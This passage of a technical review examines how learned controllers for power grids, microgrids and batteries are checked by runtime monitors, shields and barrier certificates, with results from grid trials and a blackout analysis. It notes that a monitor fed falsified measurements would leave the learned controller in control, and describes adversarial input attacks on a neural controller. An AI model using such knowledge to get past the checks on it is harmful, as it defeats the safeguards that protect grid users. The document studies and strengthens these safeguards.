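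Conventional certification also relies on models, as supporters can point out. The SIL calculation assumes a failure rate, and the monitor's threshold assumes a closing time. But an engineer can list the tank's assumptions on one page and test each of them. A model of a national grid or a workshop full of people contains far more assumptions, and engineers may overlook some of the important ones. Ammann accepts that as proofs grow, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people audit them. The objection is therefore weakest for small, well-measured plants, which conventional methods already handle best.

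### ARIA's change of direction

The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. Its original plan had strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Under the machine-learning strand, one non-profit organisation was to receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the mathematical tools.

ARIA cancelled that strand in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no team would have won the money. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

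The applications strand was meant to test the approach on physical and industrial systems, such as energy networks. In its first phase, a team from the start-up HASH studied how medicines are made and distributed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now working with industrial partners. This supply chain work is very different from closed-loop control of a factory machine.

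ARIA is letting the first-phase projects finish and may extend a few, but it dropped the planned second call for cyber-physical applications, which would have continued this work. It still lists grid balancing as a possible use. The current call, on ARIA's funding page, pays teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles while another team attacks the results.

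ARIA justifies the change by citing the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the faster feedback that software offers. Dalrymple's preferred first test was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would protect a plant's controllers from some intruders, but verifying it would not show that a learned controller and its backup keep the plant safe. According to the May 2026 thesis, later applications may produce a certificate that covers the controller and its backup together.

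## Voltage and power-flow control in transmission grids

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations and large wind and solar farms to the local networks that supply customers. Its operators have to keep three quantities within limits:

- Frequency is 50 Hz in Europe and China and 60 Hz in North America. It falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less.
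- Line loading is the current in a line divided by the most it can safely carry. Above 1, the line overheats and sags, and it may touch a tree or trip.
- Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. A common target is 0.95 to 1.05. Low voltage can stall motors, and high voltage damages insulation.

Voltage depends mainly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators can do either, while capacitors supply it and coils called shunt reactors absorb it. Transmission lines also absorb it when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when little power is flowing.

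The N-1 rule requires a grid to be within its limits now and to stay within them after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 70 MW, connect a power station to a city. With 150 MW flowing, each line carries 50 MW, but if one failed, the other two would carry 75 MW each, which is above their rating. The operator therefore has to keep the flow at or below 140 MW, although the three lines together could carry 210 MW. As with the recoverable set, whether a state is acceptable depends on what could happen next.

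### Why a grid has no off switch

Unlike a robot arm, which can usually be stopped safely, a grid cannot be shut down without causing a blackout. Restarting is slow because many power stations need outside electricity to start, and operators have to match demand to generation as they reconnect customers. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began at 12:33 p.m. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's transmission system at about 4 a.m. Attempts to restart from local power stations failed in several Spanish regions.

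Individual lines and generators can still trip, which protects them, but the rest of the grid then has to make up for their loss. A backup system for a learned grid controller therefore has to keep the grid running.

Grids already have several layers of control and protection, and none of them needs machine learning:

- Relays measure current and voltage and trip a line, transformer or generator, often within a fraction of a second.
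- Automatic controls adjust each generator's voltage and output. Others coordinate many plants, such as the automatic voltage control system that Sun Hongbin's team at Tsinghua University developed and installed. Emergency schemes disconnect generators or blocks of customers.
- Dispatchers, the control-room staff, change schedules, switch lines and instruct power stations, usually over minutes.

Emergency schemes often follow a table of faults and responses prepared in advance. *Review and Prospect of Advanced Control Technologies for Digital Power Grid* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese systems that look up a fault in such a table and carry out the listed response. The tables are fast and simple, but they are conservative and may not cover the fault that occurs. Newer versions recalculate the table as grid conditions change, though the updates can still lag behind those changes.

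The learned controllers in this section would mostly work above the automatic controls, doing part of a dispatcher's job. A learned voltage controller sends each generator a target voltage, called a set point, which the generator's own regulator maintains. If the learned controller stops, the regulators can hold the last set points. This gives dispatchers some time, but the set points become less suitable as demand changes.

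### Grid Mind

Grid Mind is a learned voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a research institute. Its task in *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) is to keep voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect.

The first test used a standard model with 14 buses and five generators. The inputs were the bus voltages and the active power (the part that delivers energy) and reactive power on the lines. The output was a set point for each generator, chosen from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05. The controller could pick only the 120 combinations that gave each generator a different value. Letting generators share values would have allowed 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and Shi and Wang found that performance fell as the number of combinations grew.

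*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a controller trained by trial and error over 10,000 rounds, with demand varying randomly between 60% and 120% of normal. The reward was positive if every voltage was in range and negative otherwise, with a large penalty if the simulator found no workable state. In round 8, the controller's command reduced the number of out-of-range voltages but left some, while in round 5,000 a single command corrected all six out-of-range voltages.

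Such results depend heavily on how much reactive power the test grid has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) tested a different controller on the same 14-bus model, with one line out of service in every test, and the controller succeeded in only 40.8% of them. The paper suggests that this was close to the physical maximum, because the generators could not supply or absorb enough reactive power in the other cases. Shi and Wang left cases where reactive power is scarce for later work.

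For real use, they planned to have Grid Mind suggest a command and show its expected effect, and to have a supervisor verify the command before it went to the grid. They expected Grid Mind to assist operators in the medium term and to run the grid on its own in the long term.

### The controller in Jiangsu

In November 2019, the team installed a later version in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of the State Grid Corporation of China. It covered the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

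1. The control centre's software provides a snapshot of the grid, with the voltage and phase angle at each bus and the active and reactive power on each line. (The phase angle is the timing of the alternating voltage.)
2. The neural network calculates a voltage set point for each plant in less than 20 milliseconds. All generators in a plant receive the same set point.
3. A power-flow program, which solves the equations for a steady grid, calculates the resulting voltages, line loadings and energy losses.

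The controller had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07, avoid overloads and cut transmission losses by at least 0.5%. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, it produced valid commands for all but about 43 of 7,249 snapshots (99.41%). In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was out of range. The controller's commands fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 of these and improved them in the other five. Transmission losses fell by 3.6% on average.

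These figures probably overstate how well the controller would handle new conditions. The team copied and shuffled the snapshots before splitting them into training and test sets, so many test cases had probably appeared in training. It also updated the training twice a week, so the figures do not describe one fixed controller.

The power-flow program calculated the improvements, and the published results do not show the controller's commands reaching any generator. Diao and colleagues describe a separate pilot of closed-loop control, then under way, that would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, but they give no results from it. The Zhangjiagang controller most likely received live data but only advised staff, or ran alongside them without affecting the grid.

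The response time of 20 milliseconds covers only the neural network's calculation. The next snapshot arrives five minutes later, so the speed is useful mainly because it leaves plenty of time to check each command before anyone uses it.

A companion study, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), shows why a fallback would help. The researchers collected 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots with voltages or line flows outside their limits and held back 1,000 for testing. They compared learned controllers with a program that tried random set points in the simulator, up to 1,000 times per case.

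| Method | Test cases left unsolved (of 1,000) | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random set points | 13 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, without randomness | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

The imitation-learning controller copied only commands that had solved a case, and it trained much faster than the others. Random trial solved all but 13 cases, including at least eight that the imitation-learning controller missed. A control centre could try the learned controller first and start a slower search if the power-flow check failed. The few cases that no method solved probably need other equipment, such as reactors, because changing the plants' set points may not be enough.

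### Tests with ISO New England

ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in six US states, helped test this approach on a model of its own system. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, ran all their tests in simulation, using the 14-bus model, an artificial 200-bus model of Illinois and ISO New England's detailed model, which they reduced to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches.

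The researchers designed the tests around operators' concerns, one of which is that the model used in training never matches the grid exactly. They trained controllers on models with the wrong impedance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes current, and tested them on models with the correct values. In the hardest case, every line's impedance was wrong by a random amount of up to 20%. On the 200-bus model, the controllers still corrected voltages in about one step, though the errors had some effect on how well they reduced losses.

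Losing lines is another concern. On the New England model, one controller was trained on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. In 5,000 test scenarios covering ten new outages, it corrected the voltages in a single step every time.

This is a good result, but ten outages are a small sample. A grid with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single outages and nearly 5.8 million possible double outages. Even if the team had chosen the ten at random, a perfect score would be consistent with failure on up to 26% of outages, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. The 5,000 scenarios do little to lower that figure, because they repeat the same ten outages under different demand and generation.

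The clearest shortcoming was that the controllers adjusted equipment unnecessarily. In one test on the 200-bus model, they could adjust 17 tap changers, switches that alter a transformer's voltage ratio and wear with use. Three controllers trained with the original reward, which was based only on voltage, moved at least 15 of the 17 in 99.5%, 98% and 86% of cases. A dispatcher would be unlikely to accept moving nearly every tap changer to correct a few voltages.

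The team then added a bonus for each tap changer left alone, which reduced the movement more for some controllers than for others. With the largest bonus, one controller usually moved six or fewer tap changers, while another still moved 11 in 7,259 of 10,000 cases. The reward therefore has to account for everything the operator wants to avoid. Even then, similar training can produce quite different controllers.

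The tests record only the steady voltages before and after a command, so they cannot show what happens in the seconds between. They include cases with wrong line data but none with a failed voltage sensor. The design also has no monitor to reject a bad command.

### Rerouting power by switching

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's topology, meaning which lines and substation equipment are connected to each other. Power divides among routes according to their impedance, so one line can overload while a neighbouring line has spare capacity. Opening a line or regrouping the connections inside a substation changes the routes. This is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but the number of combinations is enormous.

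*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the rapid growth of research on this problem to the Learning to Run a Power Network competition, which began in 2019. Researchers often use Grid2Op, a simulator in which a controller has to keep a grid running as demand changes and lines fail.

In an early study with the Dutch-German operator TenneT, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a controller to suggest switching actions to operators (*Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*). It kept a 14-bus grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. That is impressive for a controller trained on a single scenario, but it amounts to one failure about every 29 weeks.

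Larger grids are much harder to control. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark co-written by staff of the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz, reports survival rates, where 1 means that the grid kept running throughout. In a representative set of tests, the best survival rate with switching was 0.99 on the 14-bus grid but only 0.29 on the 36-bus grid and 0.28 on the 118-bus grid. Controllers that changed generator output instead scored no higher than 0.18 on any of these grids.

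### A shield based on simulation

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, adds a backup system to a topology controller. At each step:

1. The learned policy receives the line loadings, generator outputs, demand and current topology, and proposes an action.
2. A fast simulation applies the action to a copy of the grid and predicts the loading of every line one step later.
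3. The shield accepts the action if the highest predicted loading is within the limit and no part of the grid becomes cut off.
4. If the action fails, the shield replaces it.

Writing a for the action and ρ for the loading of a line, the loading test is

highest predicted ρ after action a ≤ ρ_max

The paper gives ρ_max as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. It also describes two kinds of replacement, the most similar safe action and no action. In the full design, the policy has two levels. The upper level chooses a general goal for the topology, then the lower level checks and carries out the action.

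Malik tested the design in the Grid2Op simulator in runs of at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours of simulated time at the usual five minutes per step.

| Test | Method | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, normal operation | Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
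| 14 buses, forced line outage | Policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 118 buses | Policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Safety-only method | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The best evidence for the shield comes from the outage test, where it more than tripled the simple policy's survival time. Its limits show in the runs with random actions, which lasted fewer steps than the unshielded policy even though each action passed the shield's check. The available actions were to do nothing or disconnect a line, so a random sequence could gradually weaken the grid without causing an overload at any single step.

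Malik presents safety as an invariant, a condition that always holds, but the results contradict this. After an outage, the simple policy with the shield still reached an average peak loading of 1.14, well above either limit. An outage can overload a line before the shield has acted, and rejecting a bad command does not remove that overload. Doing nothing is a poor fallback once a line is overloaded, so a Simplex design would need a backup controller that could reduce the loading.

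The 118-bus test provides little evidence about the shield's effect, because every method survived all 200 steps and the simple policy alone had almost the same peak loading as the full design. The paper also describes the safety-only method both as random actions with a shield and as a learned policy with a shield, so it is unclear which was tested.

The simulated check covers only the next step, so it can approve an action that leads to an overload later. Malik acknowledges this and proposes longer predictions. The check also does not test for the N-1 rule. In the earlier example, three lines rated at 70 MW carry 120 MW in total. If the policy proposes opening one, the simulation predicts 60 MW on each of the others, a loading of 0.86, and the shield accepts the action. If another line then fails, the last one has to carry 120 MW, or 1.71 times its rating. A shield could also simulate the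 loss of each element after every proposed action, as operators' security software does, but on a grid with 3,400 branches that means thousands of simulations for each proposal.

These tests used the same simulator to make the predictions and to stand in for the real grid, so the model behind the predictions was unusually accurate. On a real grid, the shield would have to work despite measurement errors, missing data and equipment that does not behave as documented.

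### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 involved several conditions that such a check would miss. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first there to result from overvoltage. The panel found many interacting causes and did not blame a learned controller.

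In the half hour before the blackout, power flows across the European grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the oscillations. These measures also reduced the load on the lines, and voltage rose. Spanish operators had disconnected some shunt reactors while voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

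Wind and solar plants worsened the voltage rise. Many absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units at 100 MW absorbs only 10 units at 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and voltage rose further before the trips began.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
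| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last connection, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each trip protected a plant from high voltage but also stopped the plant from absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose for the plants still connected and more of them tripped. POWER Magazine reports that some plants disconnected below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid in some conditions, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or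 440 kV, depending on their age.

The automatic schemes that serve as the last line of defence worked as designed but still failed. They disconnected customers to stop the frequency from falling, whereas the original problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further because the lines then carry less power.

Malik's shield checks for overloaded lines, so lightly loaded ones would have looked safe. Even a shield that also checked voltage would have needed the plants' real trip settings, because a simulation using the required settings would have shown some plants still running after they had disconnected. It would also have lacked data on most small rooftop solar systems, which operators could not see, and many of these shut down as voltage rose.

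A controller's speed also matters. According to POWER Magazine, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes has only about a one-in-four chance of starting a cycle in that time. It could have helped earlier in the day by keeping more reactive power in reserve, and the panel's simulations indicate a larger reserve could have prevented the cascade.

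The panel's remedies rely on conventional engineering. It recommends automatic switching of shunt reactors, checks of protection settings, local controls that make renewable plants respond directly to voltage, and emergency schemes that can recognise a rapid rise in voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the solutions as technology that operators can already deploy.

### What operators run today

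In public accounts from the United States, Europe and China, learned software mostly advises staff or supports planning. None of the accounts discussed here shows that a learned controller is running a transmission grid in closed loop.

Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities in the United States use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. An expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what data an AI system had used or why it had acted, which holds back wider use. This would be a greater problem if AI controlled the grid in closed loop.

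Grid operators are at a similar stage. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections. PJM, which serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes the summit as an exchange of ideas about what innovation could look like. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time.

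There is less evidence on European operators. TenneT's study simulated a tool for advising operators, and *RL2Grid* is a research benchmark. Both show that operators are interested in learned controllers, but not what they now use in their control rooms.

Chinese companies have gone further with live trials. In Pinghu, Zhejiang province, a model called Qihang helped dispatchers find information about the local distribution network. A dispatcher told China Daily (2025) that it had cut search time by 30% and made critical operations more than 40% more efficient. The model ran in advisory mode, with dispatchers keeping control. Xu and colleagues describe a system in Henan province that groups the grid's expected states over the coming week and identifies dangerous ones within seconds. It found a risk of oscillation at 0.23 Hz, which staff could then act on.

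State Grid's Zhejiang company is also piloting a reinforcement-learning dispatch system in Xinchang County, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). It is unclear whether a person approves the system's commands. The system works on a county distribution network, where a mistake would normally affect far fewer people than one on the transmission grid.

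Xu and colleagues at China Southern Power Grid say that limited computing power, communication and algorithm reliability still hold back large-scale use of systems that choose an emergency response after a fault in a large grid. They warn that reinforcement learning without built-in physical constraints may issue commands that exceed equipment limits.

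## Microgrids, inverters and batteries

A microgrid is a small power network with its own sources and customers, such as a campus with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. It can exchange power with the main grid or run alone (islanded operation). An islanded microgrid has to keep its own voltage and frequency within limits.

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, while most networks carry alternating current. An inverter converts one into the other by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. A grid-following inverter measures the network's voltage and delivers current in step with it. A grid-forming inverter creates the voltage itself, and an islanded microgrid with no running generator needs at least one.

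Control has to be fast because a microgrid has little energy stored in rotating machines. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, simulate one with two 2 MW diesel generators. Their rotating parts hold 4 megawatt-seconds of energy, enough to run both at full power for one second. If demand suddenly exceeds supply by 0.75 MW, the frequency starts to fall at

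60 × 0.75 / (2 × 4) ≈ 5.6 Hz per second

With no response, the frequency would fall below the study's limit of 59.5 Hz in about 0.09 seconds. Voltage can change even faster. No operator can react in that time, so the backup for a learned controller has to be automatic.

### Droop control

Droop control changes an inverter's output in proportion to the error in the local frequency or voltage. The interconnection standard IEEE 1547, published by the engineering association IEEE (2018), gives this formula for low frequency on a 60 Hz network:

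p = p₀ + (60 − d − f) / (60k)

Here p₀ is the output before the disturbance and p is the new output, both as fractions of the inverter's rating. The measured frequency is f, and d is the deadband, the small frequency error that the inverter ignores. The droop k sets the strength of the response. By default, d is 0.036 Hz and k is 0.05, so a fall of 3 Hz (5% of 60 Hz) beyond the deadband would call for a change equal to the full rating.

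Suppose a 100 kW battery inverter is delivering 40 kW when the frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. Its new output is 0.4 + (59.964 − 59.7)/3 = 0.488 of its rating, or 48.8 kW. A 50 kW inverter with the same settings would add 4.4 kW, half as much as the larger one. Both inverters measure nearly the same frequency, so they split the extra output in proportion to their ratings without exchanging messages.

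Voltage droop works the same way, with reactive power in place of active power. Grid-forming inverters often apply the rule in reverse, measuring the power they deliver and lowering their frequency or voltage as that power rises.

Droop is a natural backup controller because it needs no communication or training and is simple enough for engineers to analyse mathematically. But it cannot supply power that the source does not have, and it leaves a small error until a slower controller corrects it. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, point out that such controls also do not guarantee that frequency stays within limits in the first moments after a disturbance. Engineers therefore need to know the states from which droop can keep the microgrid safe before they rely on it.

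### Barrier certificates

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, answer this question for the voltage of a solar inverter. Their design, BC-Simplex, is a Simplex architecture with a neural network as the learned controller and droop as the backup. A barrier certificate proves that a set of states is recoverable. It is a function h of the plant's state x that meets three conditions:

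1. h(x) ≥ 0 in every state that is not unsafe.
2. h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0 in every state, with the backup controller running.

The function σ increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The third condition is the safety-filter condition with σ(h) in place of αh, and it keeps the plant inside the safe set for the same reason. A filter chooses a command that satisfies this condition, while a certificate shows that the backup's own commands always satisfy it. The certified region is often smaller than the region the voltage limits allow, and everything outside it counts as unsafe in the proof.

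A simplified example has one variable, e, the voltage error in percent, with a limit of 3% either way. Suppose the backup reduces the error at a rate proportional to its size, so de/dt = −ce for some positive constant c. Take h = 9 − e², which is positive inside the limits and negative outside. Then dh/dt = 2ce², and with σ(h) = ch the third condition becomes

2ce² + c(9 − e²) = c(9 + e²) ≥ 0

This is always true, so a voltage that starts within 3% stays there under the backup.

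A real microgrid has many interacting variables, so Damare and colleagues find h by computer. The program first searches for a Lyapunov function, which behaves like a measure of energy that keeps falling as the plant settles. It takes the largest region enclosed by this function that stays within the voltage limits, then expands and reshapes the region as far as it can while the proof still holds. The resulting certificates are polynomials with 41 terms for the simplest microgrid and 92 for the most complex.

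### Deriving the switching rule

The certificate covers the droop controller only. The monitor still has to decide whether the neural network can have one more time step without taking the plant out of the certified region. It predicts h at the end of the step with a Taylor expansion, which uses the current value of h and its rates of change under the network's command:

ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + …

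The step length η is 3.2 milliseconds. The expansion stops after a few terms, so the designers also calculate λ, the largest error that the missing terms could cause. The monitor switches to droop if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0

The value of λ is valid only within a specified range of voltages, currents and other variables, so the monitor also switches if the plant could leave that range during the step. Both tests need little computation because the monitor does not have to simulate every state the plant might reach.

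In the simplified example, suppose the learned controller raises the voltage error by 20 percentage points per second. At an error of 2.9%, h is 0.59 and its predicted value is 0.21, so the controller may continue. One step later, the error is 2.964% and the predicted value is −0.17, so droop control takes over while the voltage is still within its limit.

The published proof has a small gap here. It treats the predicted value at the end of the step as a lower limit for the whole step, but h could in principle dip below zero and recover before the step ends. Checking the expansion's lowest value over the whole step would close the gap.

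The return rule is designed to avoid rapid switching back and forth. The network regains control when

h ≥ mη × |dh/dt|

and the plant is also far enough inside its permitted range. The designer chooses m, the number of steps for which the network should be able to keep control. With m between 2 and 4, droop ran for an average of 7 to 19 steps, or about 22 to 61 milliseconds, before the network resumed control.

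Damare and colleagues consider this rule irrelevant to safety because the forward test can always switch back to droop. As written, however, their logic does not apply that test to the network's first command after it regains control, so an implementation should add it.

### Tests of the neural voltage controller

The simulated microgrid had a solar inverter, a diesel generator and a battery. The network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The network trained by reinforcement learning on a million simulated steps, with a large penalty for any command that would trigger the backup.

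The main tests ran on RTDS, a real-time power system simulator. The droop controller and monitor ran inside the simulator, while the network ran on a separate computer. A round trip between the two took 4.34 milliseconds, so each of the network's commands arrived one step late.

Starting from the same 100 states in each microgrid, the network brought the voltage to its target faster than droop control did and then kept it closer to that target.

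| Microgrid | Time to target, network | Time to target, droop | Average error, network | Average error, droop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
| Solar and diesel, islanded | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Solar, diesel and battery, islanded | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

After a switch, the response therefore takes 42% to 52% longer and the error is about four times as large while droop is in control. The monitor never intervened in these runs, so the backup system did not reduce performance.

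To check that the monitor was not too cautious, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded the 494.4-volt limit. This margin has to cover any difference between the real microgrid and the equations behind the certificate. The margin was 0.46% of the voltage, and in the same grid-connected configuration the equations differed from the RTDS simulation by at most 0.08%, though a real inverter could differ more.

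The researchers also attacked the network by searching for small changes to its inputs that would cause a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states per microgrid, they found eight, six and five successful attacks. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the backup system. This is weak evidence by itself, since 19 cases without a violation are consistent with a backup failure rate of up to about 15%, but the result agrees with the proof.

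The proof assumes that the monitor knows the true state of the microgrid. If an intruder falsified the monitor's measurements as well, the monitor could leave the network in control when it should switch to the backup controller.

Damare and colleagues then retrained the network while droop was in control. With m set to 3 or 4, the retrained network handled all the attacked states safely, though these were the same states that had prompted the retraining. With m = 2, some still caused violations.

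All of this work took place in simulation. The proof does not account for noise or other uncertainty in the plant, and the tests did not include a battery that switches between charging and discharging during a run.

### Ride-through under IEEE 1547

Equipment connected to a public distribution network also has to tolerate faults elsewhere. The 2003 edition of IEEE 1547 let small generators disconnect at any voltage. They were rare at the time, and the priority was to keep them from interfering with the local network. The cooperative utilities' publication TechSurveillance warned that, as these generators became common, sensitive trip settings could make one disturbance disconnect a large amount of generation across a wide area. The Iberian blackout later involved a similar chain of disconnections on a much larger scale.

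The 2018 edition therefore requires ride-through, meaning that equipment must stay connected during limited disturbances. NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019) explains that the standard has three performance categories, the third of which is for networks with little rotating machinery or a large share of small generators. Its voltage rules are as follows, with voltage as a fraction of nominal:

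| Voltage | Minimum ride-through time | Default time limit for tripping |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | none | 0.16 s |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 12 s, without delivering current | 13 s |
| 0.88 to 1.10 | unlimited | no trip |
| 0.70 to 0.88 | 20 s | 21 s |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 10 s | 21 s |
| Below 0.50 | 1 s, without delivering current | 2 s |

Equipment must also run continuously between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for up to 299 seconds between 57.0 and 58.8 Hz or between 61.2 and 61.8 Hz. In the third category, it must tolerate frequency changes of up to 3 Hz per second. The diesel microgrid described earlier would exceed that rate at first. The standard says its rates are meant for large interconnected systems and its ride-through rules may not apply on intentional islands, which have separate requirements.

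These rules limit what a backup system may do. If a monitor shut down an inverter because the learned controller responded badly to a voltage dip, the inverter would fail the standard, which counts self-protective tripping within the ride-through range as non-compliance. A droop backup avoids this by keeping the inverter running. But a fault that pulls the voltage down to 0.7 has already taken the microgrid outside BC-Simplex's certified region, so the certificate does not cover the recovery, and ride-through needs a separate proof or test.

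The 2018 edition is due for replacement. IEEE (2026) lists it as valid until 2028, and a separate IEEE (2026) list of active projects includes a revision authorised until the end of 2026. Inverters on transmission grids have their own standard, IEEE 2800. North America's reliability regulator has adopted parts of it, according to IEEE's power engineering society, IEEE PES. The standard for microgrid controllers, IEEE 2030.7, is also under revision, and its current edition becomes inactive in December 2027, according to NRECA's *IEEE 2030.7-Rev Update* (2026).

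### Learned frequency control

Kamal and colleagues train a neural network to make wind turbines support the frequency. A turbine's rotor holds energy that its inverter can release within a fraction of a second, which gives the slower diesel engines time to respond. For each of many simulated disturbances, an optimisation program is given the disturbance's size and calculates the smallest support that keeps the frequency within limits. The network learns to imitate the program's commands using local measurements, without receiving the disturbance's size.

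Training includes a constraint that guarantees stability by ensuring that a Lyapunov function falls at every step. The constraint uses known bounds on how steeply the network's internal functions can rise. The proof applies to a simplified linear model with one diesel generator and one wind turbine.

Stability means only that the frequency eventually settles, not that it stays above 59.5 Hz on the way. In some tests on the simplified model, it fell slightly below that limit. The training method makes this likely because the controller copies an expert that uses as little support as possible. The expert lets the frequency fall right to the limit, so any copying error can push it below. The researchers note that protective relays usually ignore such brief violations and that training with a stricter limit would add a margin.

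A more detailed simulation gave better results. After a 0.75 MW disturbance, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the network and 59.5 Hz with it. Two networks on separate turbines also kept both generators within limits in simulation without communicating, but the stability proof does not cover two networks acting together.

Hardware evidence for learned inverter control is limited. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) trained a controller by reinforcement learning, compressed it into a smaller network and ran it on a three-phase laboratory inverter. The tests compared waveform distortion, imbalance and computing time as the load changed. They show that a learned controller can run real power electronics in closed loop, but not that it would stay safe in unusual conditions.

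### Batteries

A battery can supply or absorb power almost immediately, but its inverter can become unstable if its fast internal controls interact badly with the grid. *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety filter for this problem. A learned controller proposes active and reactive power, and a second neural network classifies the resulting voltage and current as stable or unstable. If the network classifies them as unstable, a search replaces them with the nearest values it classifies as stable.

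In the frequency simulation, the largest deviation was 0.734 Hz without the battery, 0.402 Hz with the learned controller alone and 0.437 Hz with the filter added. The filter made the largest deviation about 9% larger but avoided points classified as unstable.

The researchers also tested four pairs of operating points on a laboratory inverter. The currents oscillated and became distorted at the original points but were steady at the corrected ones. In one case, the filter had reduced the active-power component of the current from 18.0 to 13.1 amps. These tests confirm the problem and the correction on real equipment, but the frequency-control loop ran only in simulation.

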